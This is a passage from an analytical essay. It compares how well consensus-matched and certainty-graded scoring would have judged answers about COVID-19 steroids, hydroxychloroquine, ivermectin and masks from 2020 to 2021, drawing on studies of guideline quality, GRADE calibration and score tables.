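The WHO and the CDC gave opposite advice on masks for two months in 2020, and the WHO and the NIH panel disagreed about steroids for ten weeks. The test uses only two bodies per question, but doctors in Germany, China or Brazil had other guidelines to follow. Surveys of pandemic guidelines suggest that there was often no official consensus to score answers against.

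### Did the guidelines agree?

Zhao and colleagues searched five databases and a few websites for COVID-19 guidelines published in English or Chinese during 2020. They kept only the newest version of each and left out less formal statements of expert opinion. Groups of three reviewers then used a standard 23-item checklist to score how carefully each of the 92 guidelines was made. The average score was 30.4%, and the average for rigour of development was 19.2%.

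Only seven of the 92 guidelines (7.6%) were based on a systematic review, a planned search for all the relevant studies. The WHO wrote three of those seven. Most of the guidelines (72.8%) had no rating system, and 66 did not explain how the panel had reached agreement, so readers of those can't tell whether "consensus" meant a formal vote or the opinion of whoever wrote the draft.

Zhao and colleagues classed some guidelines published in September and October 2020 as against steroids, about three months after the RECOVERY result. They counted "insufficient evidence" as against, so a few of these panels may have been undecided rather than opposed. By then, even "insufficient evidence" was out of date for patients on oxygen or ventilators. Panels apparently found it easier to agree before there was much evidence to act on. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues cite, had found treatment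 guidelines highly consistent at a time when no treatment was known to work.

The disagreement lasted well beyond the first year. *Comparison of WHO versus national COVID-19 therapeutic guidelines across the world* (Cokljat, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 national guidelines, collected in late 2022, with the WHO's version of that July. Nine did not recommend steroids at all. Nineteen still recommended hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and five recommended ivermectin. One listed a herbal drink devised by a senior politician. In all, 93% recommended at least one treatment that had failed in large trials.

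Guidance on mothers and newborns varied even more. *First do no harm overlooked* scored documents from 101 countries for agreement with the WHO on a scale from 0 to 11. No country scored above 9, and nine countries scored 0.

Some guidelines may have disagreed less than they seem to. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* defines recommendations as discordant if they address the same question but give inconsistent guidance. In Cokljat's sample, 92 of the 109 guidelines did not use the WHO's definition of COVID-19 severity, so two panels could use "severe" to describe different patients.

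### Three panels reading the same trials

Wüstner and colleagues followed three sets of guidelines until the end of February 2021: seven versions from the WHO, five from German medical societies and 21 from the NIH panel. They listed the studies of COVID-19 patients that each version cited, directly or through a review, and compared them with all the studies they could find in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers.

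Only 9.2% of the patients in the published steroid studies had taken part in randomised trials, compared with 56.6% in the studies that the guidelines cited. RECOVERY alone had almost four times as many patients as all the other randomised steroid trials together. The panels had clearly looked for trials among many weaker studies. But the count includes every study that a panel cited, even those it cited only to criticise, such as the Wuhan cohort, so it doesn't measure influence. Three drug companies funded this analysis, and their employees helped to plan it.

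The German panel mentioned RECOVERY's press release on dexamethasone the day it came out, but waited for the peer-reviewed paper and changed its advice 35 days after the release. The NIH panel took nine days and the WHO took 78. The slower panels had some reason for caution, since the Surgisphere paper had misled the WHO only weeks earlier. But the mark for the same correct answer depended for weeks on which guideline the examiner used.

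The panels disagreed for longer where there was no large trial, as with anticoagulants. Blood clots are common in severe COVID-19, and by early 2021 the WHO and the NIH panel advised the standard preventive dose of an anticoagulant for hospital patients. The German panel also allowed a higher dose for some patients at extra risk of clots. For evidence on deaths, the WHO relied on data from 4,389 patients in New York, while the NIH panel cited an analysis of 141 critically ill patients in Colorado. Wüstner and colleagues found 141 studies of anticoagulants, 140 of them observational, which together did not settle the dose.

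Doctors' use of steroids also changed unevenly across regions. *Implementation of Recommendations on the Use of Corticosteroids in Severe COVID-19* covers 434,851 patients and reports that steroid use rose over time, but that the rise was clearly associated with the RECOVERY and WHO publications only in Europe. Raters from different regions might therefore have disagreed about what the consensus was.

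### How long a recommendation lasts

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service, kept its COVID-19 advice as "living guidelines". Staff searched for new evidence every week and could change one recommendation without revising the whole document. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long each recommendation lasted before NICE updated or withdrew it, between March 2020 and August 2022.

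| Recommendations | Number | Median lifespan in days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 |
| Drug treatments | 205 | 335 |
| Treatments other than drugs | 80 | 775 |
| Based on quantitative evidence | 60 | 321 |
| Based on committee consensus | 1,074 | 739 |

At that rate, NICE would have changed or withdrawn more than half of the entries in a year-old answer key on drug treatment. Its ordinary guidelines had a median life of about five years.

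Updates included changes other than reversals. NICE might have reworded a recommendation, moved it to another guideline or withdrawn it, so advice took longer to change direction than these figures suggest. But a recommendation counted as current until NICE published the update, even if the evidence had already changed. Publication came an average of 29 days after something triggered an update, or 38 days if the recommendation rested on quantitative evidence.

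The last two rows pose the biggest problem for scoring answers by official consensus. About nine in ten recommendations rested on committee consensus, meaning here that they cited no references, and these lasted more than twice as long as those based on numbers. The comparison is imperfect because many of the consensus recommendations concerned how to run services. But advice based on a committee's opinion may survive because nobody tests it, while new trials can overturn advice based on earlier ones, so how long a recommendation lasts is poor evidence that it is right.

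### Advice that answers a different question

Panels also have to consider money and supply, as the shortage of medical masks showed in 2020. In Cokljat's sample, 36 guidelines recommended at least one monoclonal antibody, a costly laboratory-made protein that blocks the virus. Average national income per head was about $32,000 in the countries that issued those guidelines and $11,000 in the rest, though there is no reason to think the antibodies worked better in rich countries. A respondent in a poor country who said in 2022 that an antibody helped could have lost marks for contradicting a guideline that left it out because of its price.

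Unless a panel publishes its reasons, "do not use" looks the same whether the drug failed, the evidence was thin or the health service couldn't afford it. This is harder to notice than disagreement or outdated advice. An examiner with both documents can see that two bodies disagree, and someone who follows the trials can spot outdated advice, though that person has little need for the official answer key.

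### Can a consensus key be repaired?

One remedy is to average the positions of several bodies, counting "for" as 0.9 and "against" as 0.1, and to score each answer as 1 minus its squared distance from that average. On 15 July 2020 the NIH panel was for steroids and the WHO was against, so the average was 0.5. Always-unsure then scores 1.00, the evidence-graded answer of 0.80 scores 0.91, and always-yes scores 0.84. Scored against the outcome, the same answers get 0.75, 0.96 and 0.99, which reverses their order. The two bodies disagreed because one updated its guidance faster, but averaging makes this look like doubt about whether the drug works.

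Averaging works better with more guideline bodies and more time. In late 2022, 92% of the national guidelines Cokljat reviewed recommended steroids, 17% hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and 5% ivermectin, so the majority was right about all three. But this was more than two years after RECOVERY reported on steroids and hydroxychloroquine. Many countries, especially poorer ones, also follow the WHO, so their errors are not independent. In May 2020 the WHO and the NIH panel were both wrong about steroids for most of the patients in the claim, so averaging their positions could not have corrected the error.

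Another remedy is to accept only guidelines based on systematic reviews. This would shrink Zhao's 92 guidelines to seven and leave little or nothing for the early months. *Scope, quality, and inclusivity of clinical guidelines* (Dagens, Sigfrid and colleagues, 2020) identified 18 national COVID-19 guidelines, and according to Zhao and colleagues, none of the early guidelines in that review used evidence from systematic reviews. The rule also would not have prevented the best-known mistake, the WHO's advice against routine steroids in May 2020. The WHO cited a systematic review for that advice, but the review was based on weak studies of cohorts with COVID-19, SARS and MERS.

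Scoring answers against a later consensus avoids most of the lag. Cokljat and colleagues did something close to this when they gave countries points for agreeing with the WHO's guideline of July 2022. But a later consensus has the same drawbacks as the outcome score, including that nobody can use it at the time an answer is given.

Later advice can be the wrong standard for scoring an earlier answer. Some antibodies worked in trials but then failed to neutralise newer variants in the laboratory. A later recommendation against them does not make an earlier "yes" wrong, because the virus had changed. The score can also depend on which later date the examiner chooses. The WHO at first advised against remdesivir, an antiviral drug, but by July 2022 conditionally recommended it for some patients with milder illness.

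Averaging seems the most useful of these repairs, provided that the bodies work independently and have had time to read the evidence.

### The case for deferring to panels

A good panel can review far more evidence than one rater can. *Living methods for living guidelines* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024) describes the Australian group that searched for new COVID-19 studies every day and updated its guidelines more than 130 times in three years. Specialists in evidence summarised the studies, and clinical panels discussed them before the group published anything. A doctor who marks answers between shifts cannot do the same, and may know only the studies that made the news.

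Such panels also resist weak claims. For much of 2020 and 2021, the Australian group recommended most new drugs "only in research" because the trials were small or poor. When outsiders pressed it to accept observational evidence for some treatments but not others, it could point to methods it had already published. An individual rater has no such protection against persuasive colleagues or bad headlines. Official caution about ivermectin served people well for much the same reason.

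Scoring by consensus is also quick, because anyone can check an answer against a dated guideline, usually within minutes. Grading the evidence takes a trained team much longer, and two teams that graded the ivermectin evidence still gave ratings two levels apart. An examiner with thousands of answers to mark and no expertise in reviewing trials is quite likely to make fewer errors by deferring to a careful panel than by judging the evidence alone.

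This argument supports deferring to panels that review the evidence carefully, but most of the 92 guidelines in Zhao's review show little sign of such work. A WHO guideline scored highest in that review, so the WHO was a reasonable choice for the test. Even so, Cokljat and colleagues accuse the WHO of making errors in data extraction and giving confusing grades for certainty of evidence, including "moderate" for steroids in severe disease despite the size of the RECOVERY trial.

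### What has happened to the official bodies

Some of the best guidelines to use as answer keys no longer exist in their old form. The Australian government stopped funding its guideline group at the end of 2022. The NIH panel issued its final update in February 2024, and the NIH closed the guidelines' website that August. An examiner can still mark a 2021 answer against an archived copy, but the NIH has no current position on COVID-19 treatment to compare it with.

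A more troubling change came on 5 January 2026, when the CDC stopped recommending six childhood vaccines for all children. Becker's Hospital Review's *Uncertainty rises in wake of CDC vaccine overhaul* reports that the agency did so without consulting the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the expert panel that reviews such advice. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said the change followed an exhaustive review of the evidence and brought the country into line with international consensus. A month earlier, CDC scientists had prepared slides showing that the US was already in line with comparable countries.

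Doctors and states began to turn to other sources of vaccine guidance. By 20 January, 28 states had vaccine guidelines that differed from the federal schedule, according to a count by the health policy organisation KFF, reported in HealthDay's *Doctors Turn to Pediatric Group's Vaccine Schedule After CDC Changes* (2026). In March a federal judge froze the advisory committee, ruling that most of the members Kennedy had appointed were unqualified. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* adds that Kennedy had still not seated replacements after a new flu vaccine was approved in August. Four large medical societies issued their own joint advice for the autumn, according to CIDRAP's *Vaccine recommendations and access, plus measles deaths*.

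Even the CDC's position became hard to classify. TechTarget's *Medical groups continue to diverge from CDC on fall vaccine schedule* found that some CDC material recommended a first COVID-19 vaccine dose for all adults, while other material said people under 65 should decide with a clinician.

The official position on US vaccine questions is now a different kind of answer key from the NIH panel's treatment advice in 2020. The panel read the evidence imperfectly, but it changed its advice within days of a large trial, so a change in its position gave an outsider some reason to think that the evidence had changed. The January 2026 vaccine change gave much less reason, because it bypassed the committee that reviews the evidence. In *Medical groups release 2026-2027 flu, COVID and RSV vaccine recommendations*, Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins told Scripps News that the underlying evidence had not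 changed dramatically and that the main difference was who interpreted it.

Politics had affected official advice before, as with hydroxychloroquine. The CDC's troubles are also not evidence about the quality of advice from NICE or the WHO. An examiner could replace the CDC with the medical societies, which is probably the better choice for vaccines. But the examiner would then have to decide which body reads the evidence well, and consensus-matched scoring was attractive because the examiner did not have to judge the evidence.

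## Whether certainty grades predict which findings last

Scoring answers by certainty of evidence instead of official consensus depends on the certainty grades being calibrated. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no list of which medical claims are true, so researchers have checked whether graded findings hold up when new trials arrive.

### Fifty settled questions, replayed

Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 findings that trials had already settled, drawn from 37 Cochrane reports. Each finding was rated high certainty and based on more than eight randomised trials. For each one, the researchers pooled only the earliest trials, perhaps the first four or the first six. This produced 160 snapshots of the evidence as a reviewer might have seen it years earlier. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the snapshots, two to each, without seeing the final results.

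An early estimate counted as stable if it was close in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. A result is usually called statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes "no effect". The team tried three definitions of "close".

The experts' expectations came from an earlier survey by Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015), reported in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*. It asked for the minimum chance that an estimate with each grade would hold. The answers averaged 86% for high certainty, 61% for moderate and 34% for low. The survey fixed the minimum for very low certainty at 0%, so the 33% ceiling for that grade comes only from the 34% minimum for low certainty.

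Of the 17 snapshots graded high, 12 or 13 (71% or 76%) were stable, depending on the definition. Fifteen would have met the experts' expectation, so the shortfall was only two or three snapshots. The mismatch for the lowest grade is harder to dismiss. On the strictest definition, 54% of the 24 snapshots with that grade were stable, with a confidence interval from 33% to 74%. Moderate grades did about as well as expected.

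Gartlehner and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is whether stable findings tend to have higher grades than unstable ones, regardless of the exact percentages. They used the concordance index, which compares every pair of one stable and one unstable snapshot. A pair scores 1 if the stable snapshot has the higher grade, 0.5 if the grades are equal, and 0 otherwise. The index is the average score, and a coin toss would give 0.5. The grades scored 0.56 to 0.58.

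Ties pull this index towards 0.5. Roughly a third of the pairs should be ties, given how the 160 grades were spread. An index of 0.57 therefore means that when two grades differed, the stable finding had the higher one about 60% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

The team then chose the percentage within each expected range that was closest to what it had observed: 86%, 71%, 60% and 33%. With these numbers, calibration was satisfactory on two of the three definitions. But the team chose them after seeing the results, so they would need to be confirmed in a new sample. Changing the percentages also can't improve the concordance index, which depends only on the order of the grades.

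Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many of the low grades were too strict. I would discount that somewhat, because the study's design probably made weak evidence look more reliable than it is. Every snapshot came from a question whose evidence was eventually graded high certainty, which rarely happens unless the trials broadly agree. The sample therefore excluded treatments whose evidence stayed thin or contradictory. The final pooled estimates also included the early trials, so the team was comparing each early estimate partly with itself.

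### Reviews before and after an update

Cochrane's reviewers update their reviews when new trials appear, which allows a more natural test. In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) compared the original and updated grades of 207 reviews. The odds that low or very low evidence rose to moderate or high were about twice the odds that moderate or high evidence fell to low or very low. No high or moderate evidence fell to very low.

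The team also compared the effects themselves and found the same average shift, a ratio of 1.02, whether the grade had risen or fallen. They saw this as a challenge to current grading methods. But the comparison covered only 33 reviews whose grade rose and 16 whose grade fell, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Djulbegovic also worked on *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), which covers 150 Cochrane reviews and their updates. The table shows how often the main result kept both its direction and statistical significance. The intervals come from a standard calculation on the counts.

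| Original grade | Reviews | Direction and significance unchanged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% | 78% to 98% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% | 61% to 86% |
| Low | 48 | 65% | 50% to 77% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% | 57% to 87% |

A high grade is therefore informative. Only two of the 29 high-certainty findings changed, and the typical estimate moved by a factor of 1.06. Among the lower three grades, very low evidence held up as often as moderate evidence, and low evidence held up least often, though chance could easily explain its lower rate. These three grades may still differ in reliability, but an examiner has no basis in these figures for treating them differently.

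The number of faults in the evidence was a better predictor than the grade of whether a finding would last. Results were unchanged in 93% of reviews with no faults, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. A grade is largely a tally of faults, but one very serious fault can lower it by two levels, so evidence with one fault can end up with the same grade as evidence with two.

A stricter measure gave a clearer pattern. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects estimates?*, used the same 150 pairs of reviews but counted an estimate as stable only if its size stayed within a 10% margin. The chance of stability fell by about 20% with each step down in grade. With a 5% margin the trend was less clear, although 53% of high-certainty estimates were stable, compared with 25% of all the others. The grades may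 therefore predict the stability of an effect's size better than that of its direction, but confirming this would require a different set of reviews.

High certainty is also rare. For *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years*, Starck and Boutron (2025) used a language model to extract almost 60,000 grades. In their preliminary results, 7% were high, 24% moderate, 37% low and 33% very low. More than nine in ten graded outcomes therefore fall into the three lower grades, and the updates showed no clear difference between those grades.

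### How far graders agree

Two reviewers can't both be well calibrated if they give the same evidence different grades. In the snapshot study, agreement between graders was 0.56 (interval 0.40 to 0.68), where 1 is perfect agreement. Six of the 13 graders had used GRADE for five or fewer reviews, which may have lowered the figure.

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues had 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rate the evidence on 16 outcomes. Agreement among the members was 0.27 when they went by overall impression and 0.72 when they followed GRADE, and the students improved almost as much. Using four raters instead of two raised reliability to about 0.8, but having pairs discuss their ratings and settle on one did not help. An examiner who wants a more consistent marking key should therefore probably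 collect more independent grades rather than have raters agree on one.

Both studies asked people to grade the same prepared evidence, so neither agreement figure reflects differences in which trials graders choose. The two ivermectin teams disagreed mainly because they had chosen different trials before grading began. The rating method also affects the grade. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency* tested a new way to rate those two faults on 2,516 meta-analyses. The new method lowered the certainty grade by the same number of levels as the traditional method in only 59% of them.

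### A stable estimate can still be wrong

Gartlehner and colleagues used stability because researchers can rarely know a treatment's true effect. Stability is a reasonable substitute for accuracy, but an estimate can have one without the other in several ways.

An estimate can't change much if little new evidence arrives. In the 2022 study, 71 updates had each added only one trial, although Djulbegovic and colleagues found the same pattern when they analyzed reviews with more new trials separately. Errors in old trials also remain in the pooled data. The ivermectin meta-analyses from January and June 2021 both included the Egyptian trial that was later withdrawn. Both found a large, statistically significant reduction in deaths, so the finding would have counted as stable in a study of this kind.

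Imprecise results can look stable too. Cochrane's first estimate of ivermectin's effect on deaths in hospital was compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm. A few more small trials would probably have left it non-significant, and it would have counted as unchanged even though no one had learned whether the drug worked. This may be part of the reason why evidence graded very low did so well in the updates. A non-significant result is also poor evidence that a treatment does nothing. According to a research abstract quoted in *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), such results in Cochrane's database often correspond to important effects.

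An estimate can also change while the claim survives. The estimated effect of steroids on deaths among the sickest COVID-19 patients shrank as more trials came in, but the claim that steroids lower deaths remained true. Reversals of direction are much rarer than changes in significance. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* covers 54 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth whose figures changed in an update. About a fifth changed in significance, but only five changed direction, all with estimates close to no effect. Judging stability by direction alone would therefore make even weak evidence look almost certain.

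A very low grade does not indicate whether a treatment works. In spring 2020, the evidence was weak for both steroids and hydroxychloroquine, but only steroids turned out to work.

### What GRADE's defenders reply

The best reply is that these studies test an older meaning of certainty, because GRADE's 2017 definition concerns thresholds and ranges, not particular estimates. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a treatment that prevents 13 strokes per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 20. If preventing 5 is enough to justify the treatment, certainty can be high. If later trials lowered the estimate to 8, a study of stability might record a substantial change, but the graded claim, that the treatment prevents at least 5 strokes, would still be true. Gartlehner is one of the paper's co-authors.

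I find this partly persuasive, and it suits a test that scores claims rather than estimates. But the US guidance that Gartlehner's graders followed defined certainty partly by whether findings would remain stable, and some reviewers still explain the grades that way. *Synergy or Dominance*, a meta-analysis on caffeine, carbohydrate and exercise, defines high certainty to mean that further studies are unlikely to change the estimate materially. The new definition changes what a fair test would have to measure, but it doesn't show that the grades are calibrated.

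Another defence of GRADE is that the graders are at fault, not the system. In *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues still consider GRADE a suitable way to convey uncertainty, and attribute its poor predictions to grades that were generally too low. This defence is little help to an examiner, who has to use the grades that people actually give.

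Some overlap between neighbouring grades is also inevitable. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) treats the seriousness of each fault as a point on a continuum. In one malaria example, the number of patients was too small if reviewers planned for a 25% reduction in risk but large enough if they planned for 30%. A body of evidence that falls short of such a threshold loses a level, even though it may differ very little from one that meets it.

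Cochrane reviews also consist mostly of randomised trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE may separate trials from observational studies much better than it separates one group of trials from another. They recall that observational studies had indicated that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, until a high-quality trial suggested the opposite. The updates contain few cases like this, so they are little help in estimating how often observational evidence, such as the early evidence on hydroxychloroquine, turns out to be wrong.

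### Another table of probabilities

The test used assumed values for q, which could be replaced with estimates from the 150 updates. The observed shares would give a q of 0.75 for very low-certainty evidence and 0.65 for low-certainty evidence. It is implausible that the lower grade should have the higher q, so it makes more sense to pool the three lower grades. Of the 121 findings in those grades, 86 (71%) kept their direction and significance.

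| Certainty grade | Original q, in favour | Alternative q, in favour | Alternative q, against |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Low | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Very low | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Where the evidence favours neither side, q stays at 0.5.

The alternative values depend on the assumptions that claims come true exactly as often as findings with the same grade keep their direction and significance, and that the COVID-19 evidence of 2020 and 2021 behaved like the trials in Cochrane's reviews. These assumptions are surely too generous to the weakest evidence. For example, under the alternative table, the chance that hydroxychloroquine lowered deaths would be 0.71 on 31 March 2020. A confident "yes" would score 0.964, just ahead of "nobody knows" at 0.956. Under the original table, the scores were 0.88 and 1.00.

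The alternative is therefore more useful for checking how much the results depend on the original values than for replacing them. Its result for moderate evidence is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because a confident "yes" scores higher than "unsure" only when q is above 0.70. If 84 of the 121 findings had held instead of 86, q would have been 0.69 and "unsure" would have scored higher.

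## The scores added up across questions and dates

Four claims at six dates make 24 cells. Each cell in the next table gives the outcome score of the official-position answer, then the score of the evidence-graded answer. The ivermectin row uses the grade from Popp and colleagues. Masks have two rows because nobody has settled that claim.

| Claim | 31 Mar 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 15 Jul 2020 | 31 Dec 2020 | 15 Feb 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 |
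|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 0.19 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 0.47 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Ivermectin | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Masks, if true | 0.19 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.88 |
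| Masks, if false | 0.99 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.19 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.58 |

A claim's mean is the average of its six scores. For the official-position answer on steroids, that is (0.19 + 0.19 + 0.59 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99) / 6 = 3.94 / 6, or 0.66. The other three respondents give the same answer on every date, so their scores don't change within a claim.

| Answer | Steroids | Hydroxychloroquine | Ivermectin | Masks, true / false | Three drugs | All four, masks true / false |
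|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.66 |
| Evidence-graded | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| Always-yes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.99 / 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.39 |
| Always-no | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
| Always-unsure | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 |

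The evidence-graded answer scores higher than the official-position answer on the three drugs, 0.84 to 0.75, and stays ahead however the mask question is resolved. Each answer gets the best possible marks under its own scheme (an average of 0.88 for the official-position answer), so an examiner who used consensus-matched scoring to pick the best respondent would have picked the less accurate one.

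The lead is uneven. The official-position answer does better on ivermectin, on the drugs at every date from December 2020, and very slightly better on masks if the claim is true.

| Answer and claims | 31 Mar 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 15 Jul 2020 | 31 Dec 2020 | 15 Feb 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official-position, three drugs | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Evidence-graded, three drugs | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
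| Official-position, with masks true | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Evidence-graded, with masks true | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Official-position, with masks false | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Evidence-graded, with masks false | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On the three drugs, always-yes averages 0.46 on every date, always-no 0.72 and always-unsure 0.75.

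### Before and after the first large trials

RECOVERY reported on both steroids and hydroxychloroquine in June 2020. In the four cells before then, the official-position answer averages 0.33 and the evidence-graded answer 0.75. In the eight cells after, they average 0.94 and 0.96. The remaining gap comes from the July 2020 steroid cell, when the WHO had not yet changed its advice. In the other seven cells, the official-position answer averages 0.99 and the evidence-graded answer 0.96.

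So once a large trial has reported and the official bodies have updated their positions to match, the two schemes hardly differ over which confident answer to reward. They still differ over "nobody knows", which scores 0 under consensus-matched scoring and 0.91 under certainty-graded scoring. The 0.91 looks too high, because "nobody knows" is a poor answer by then.

Before the large trials, grading the weak studies then available scored no better than always-unsure, once all six ivermectin cells are counted as early. They belong there because journals had published ivermectin trials with several hundred patients by the end of 2021, but none close to RECOVERY's size. That makes ten early cells, over which the evidence-graded answer and always-unsure both average 0.75.

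A much cruder rule would have scored just as well on the drug questions. A respondent who said 0.5 until a randomised trial with thousands of patients reported, and then 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the result, would also have averaged 0.84. The evidence-graded answer scored well because it avoided confident errors in the spring and then changed to match RECOVERY's results. Distinguishing low from very low certainty made almost no difference.

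### Which scheme puts the right answer first?

Another way to compare the schemes is by how they rank two confident answers, 0.9 and 0.1, when one later proved right. The table counts the cells in which each scheme scored the right answer higher than, the same as, or lower than the wrong one.

| Claims and scheme | Right answer higher | Level | Right answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs, consensus-matched | 9 | 5 | 4 |
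| Three drugs, certainty-graded | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| All four with masks true, consensus-matched | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| All four with masks true, certainty-graded | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| All four with masks false, consensus-matched | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| All four with masks false, certainty-graded | 9 | 12 | 3 |

For the drugs, both schemes score the right answer above the wrong one in nine cells. Consensus-matched scoring puts the wrong answer higher in four cells, and certainty-graded scoring does so in only one, hydroxychloroquine in March 2020. In most of the other difficult cells, certainty-graded scoring gives the two confident answers the same score and "unsure" a higher one.

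Whether a tie counts as a success depends on what the scores are for. A tie doesn't help a doctor choose between two confident colleagues, but someone training a respondent would probably prefer it to rewarding the wrong answer.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Several choices in the test could reasonably have been made differently. The next table shows the means recalculated under alternative choices, with the official-position answer first in each cell.

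| Change | Three drugs | All four, masks true | All four, masks false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.81 |
| Alternative probabilities for the grades | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.78 |
| Bryant's grade for ivermectin | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.76 |
| Emergency authorisation as no position | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| "Only in trials" as no position | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.81 |
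| WHO alone | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| US body alone | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.81 |

None of these changes reverses the ranking on its own. The alternative probabilities come from the updated reviews in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*. They lower the evidence-graded answer's score most on hydroxychloroquine in March 2020, from 0.70 to 0.50. The answer regains some of that loss in May.

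Two changes together can reverse the result. If we use Bryant's grade for ivermectin and code the emergency authorisation as no position, the official-position answer leads on the drugs by 0.786 to 0.778. If we use Bryant's grade and instead code "only in trials" as no position, it leads by 0.781 to 0.778. In both cases it also leads if the mask claim is true, but not if the claim is false. These margins are tiny, but each choice behind them is defensible, and coding an emergency authorisation as no position is arguably the better reading.

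Using Bryant's grade also removes certainty-graded scoring's advantage over consensus-matched scoring in the ranking test. Both methods then rank the right drug answer higher in nine cells, level in five and lower in four. If the authorisation is also counted as no position, consensus-matched scoring comes out slightly ahead, because it ranks the wrong answer higher in only two cells.

Bryant's grade for the last date is hard to defend, however. Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's health authority, pointed out that any meta-analysis containing the withdrawn Egyptian trial was not valid. Tools for Practice's *Opening a can of helminths*, a short evidence review published in September 2021, looked for good trials with outcomes that matter to patients and discouraged using the drug. If an examiner applies Bryant's grade in December 2020 and February 2021 but drops it by the end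 of 2021, the evidence-graded answer averages 0.80 on the drugs. It then stays ahead under either recoding of official advice alone but falls behind if both apply.

Another objection is that the official-position answer loses because the test sets it at 0.9 or 0.1, figures that no guideline panel ever gave. This is fair. Over the six dates, the two bodies took a side on the drugs 24 times, and 17 of those positions (71%) agreed with the later outcome, so 0.9 was far too confident. But the best fixed confidence, chosen with hindsight, would have been 0.71, and it would have raised the official-position answer's score only from 0.75 to 0.78. Overconfidence therefore explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

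### Why always saying no does so well

The always-no answer uses no evidence, yet it averages 0.72 on the drugs, close to the official-position answer's score. The always-unsure answer is even closer, at 0.75. If the mask claim is false, always-no averages 0.79 over all four claims, well above the official-position answer at 0.66 and just below the evidence-graded answer at 0.81. In that case, always-no would score highest if the evidence-graded answer used either Bryant's grade or the alternative probabilities.

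If someone gives the same answer to every claim, their average score depends only on the share of claims that are true. When that share is f, always answering "no" averages 0.99 − 0.80f, which beats always answering "unsure" if f is below 30%. Here one drug in three worked, so always answering "no" scores slightly lower than always answering "unsure".

The true share of old drugs that worked against COVID-19, out of those tried, was probably lower than that. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* lists treatments that had some support in early 2020, including lopinavir with ritonavir (two HIV drugs), convalescent plasma, vitamin D and a clot-dissolving drug, along with "many other drugs". It names dexamethasone, tocilizumab and baricitinib as successes in RECOVERY, the last two only in some severe cases. If one such drug in ten works, always answering no averages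 0.91, higher than the evidence-graded answer's 0.84 in this test.

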